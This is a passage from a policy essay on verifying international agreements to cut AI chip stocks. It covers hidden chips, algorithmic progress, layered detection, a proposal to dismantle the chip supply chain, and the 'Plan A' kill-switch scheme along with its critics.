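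Removing chips still has some effect, because the owner can run fewer copies of a model at once and has less capacity to improve it. The draft would also limit further training of existing models to a tenth of the amount it allows for new ones. But running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it, and a few hidden racks might be enough for a military or intelligence service that needed only a few thousand copies.

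The methods survive as well. According to the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount of computation needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. The time until the remaining chips can train what the whole stock could train before is therefore

years = log(1 ÷ share left) ÷ log 3

Under Greenblatt's deal, better algorithms would make up for the 90% cut in 25 months for an honest country that kept only 10% of its chips. A country that hid 5% of its original stock would have 14.5% left and would need about 21 months, four months less. If the agreement removed only half the chips, even an honest country would be back where it started in under eight months.

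This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate, which they might not. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so destroying most chips would probably slow this progress too. But progress is also uneven: the transformer, the design behind current language models, gave about two years' worth of improvement by itself. The parties to an agreement might get little warning of another advance that large.

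The trend also makes any fixed limit less effective over time. If it continued for five years, 16 H100s could train a model that takes about 3,900 today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research as well as hardware. They think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors also cannot take an inventory of what researchers know the way they can count chips before destroying them.

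### Combining weak checks

No single method overcomes all these limits, so Scher and colleagues combine many. Sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews and informants all look for the same hidden chips in different ways. Suppose four methods each have a 25% chance of exposing a site in a given year, which is close to Epoch AI's guess at the share of chip diversion that journalists and prosecutors detect. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

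1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

and after two years it is 90%. A government that thinks it has only one chance in ten of hiding a site for two years may decide not to try.

In practice the methods aren't independent. A government that runs a secret site can falsify the sales records, coach the technicians and arrest the informant, so one effort may defeat three checks at once. The combination is strongest when the evidence comes from sources the government doesn't control, such as foreign suppliers and satellites.

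### Dismantling the supply chain

David Krueger, a computer scientist, proposes an international commitment to get rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks this would avoid having to choose between letting AI development continue unchecked and having governments watch everything people do with computers. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price. Afterwards, they might need to monitor people who had worked in the industry, but not the whole population.

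He mainly argues that the industry depends heavily on TSMC and ASML. He adds that no single TSMC employee knows the whole process, so dispersing the staff would make it hard for anyone to start again.

Dismantling the chip supply chain has a lot in its favor as a form of observed dismantling. Inspectors can't lose track of a chip factory the way they can a chip, and they could watch workers break up the lithography machines one by one. Scher and colleagues don't recommend this measure, but they estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if the parties decommissioned both the chips and their supply chain. That would largely fix the main weakness of shutting chips down or storing them, which is that a country could easily restore them.

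The drawbacks are also large, because TSMC makes processors for phones, laptops and cars as well as AI chips. Krueger says that consumers would lose little from going back ten years in AI hardware, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. He may be right about the finished products, but negotiators would still need to know which production lines to keep. A reader of his essay asked whether he meant to close TSMC entirely, and negotiators would have to settle that in an annex.

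Krueger also acknowledges that any such effort would miss some hardware. A member of the team behind a rival proposal, Plan A, has argued that a secret project with 100,000 processors would matter little strategically in a world full of monitored data centres, but might matter a great deal if the rest had been destroyed. The same was true of the guns in the barn. Because any chips that inspectors miss would be the only ones left, an agreement to dismantle the supply chain needs a more accurate count of existing chips than Greenblatt's deal does.

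### Plan A: keeping the chips under threat

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay AI far more capable than any human by a decade, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep training AI there under a capability limit that the two countries raise together.

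Plan A would keep the chips under threat of destruction if the deal collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that the rival would control, and data centres in third countries where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. The same summary estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large sites that owners could declare, and that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

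Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5%. A less reassuring
passage from the plan's own analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection.

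A small share of the world's computing can be a large share of one country's. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives China's share before the deal as 8%, so a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be more than a sixth of China's own stock. This is tolerable under Plan A, where the monitored projects keep getting bigger. If the parties had instead agreed to destroy 90% of their declared chips, China would still have about 26% of its original capacity, including the hidden chips.

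Forethought, a research organisation, is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but worries about what happens if the deal fails. In the plan's scenario, computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it about 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

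The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Forethought sees three problems. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the cheat could have copied its models elsewhere. Destroying the data centres might also take days if the cheat had prepared to defend them. The other government might decide not to act, because it would lose its own data centres in the exchange without catching up. For the destruction to be effective, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the industry that AI had built. The third problem seems the most serious, since it would remain even if the detectors and the kill switches worked perfectly.

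The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that early-warning radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present situation, and invited the critic to suggest improved rules.

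Forethought leans towards freezing the hardware and letting software improve slowly. It argues that governments could add chips later if they had to, but would find it very hard to get rid of thousands of valuable data centres once their economies depended on them. The drawback is that better software, unlike chips, can leak to secret projects. The Plan A team chose to expand hardware partly for that reason, although *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that limiting computing would be easier to enforce.

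In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman doubts that the two governments would get as far as testing any of this. Each would still have to trust the other's opening declaration, and a valuable data centre within a rival's reach might tempt somebody to strike first during a false alarm. Washington would be least likely to make the concessions that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms. He notes that *AI 2040* itself gives the plan only a 3–15% chance of happening, and a deal like it about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

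If the chance of failure is that high, it matters a great deal what each side would own when the agreement ended. After an observed removal, each would have its permitted chips and any others it had hidden or could make or buy. Under Plan A, each would have far more computing capacity than when it signed, unless somebody had carried out the threat.

Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations, such as notifications, limited access to declared civilian clusters and crisis hotlines, and build on them. The United States and China have barely begun. Their channel for AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November 2026, and press accounts of their talks mention no exchange of chip counts.
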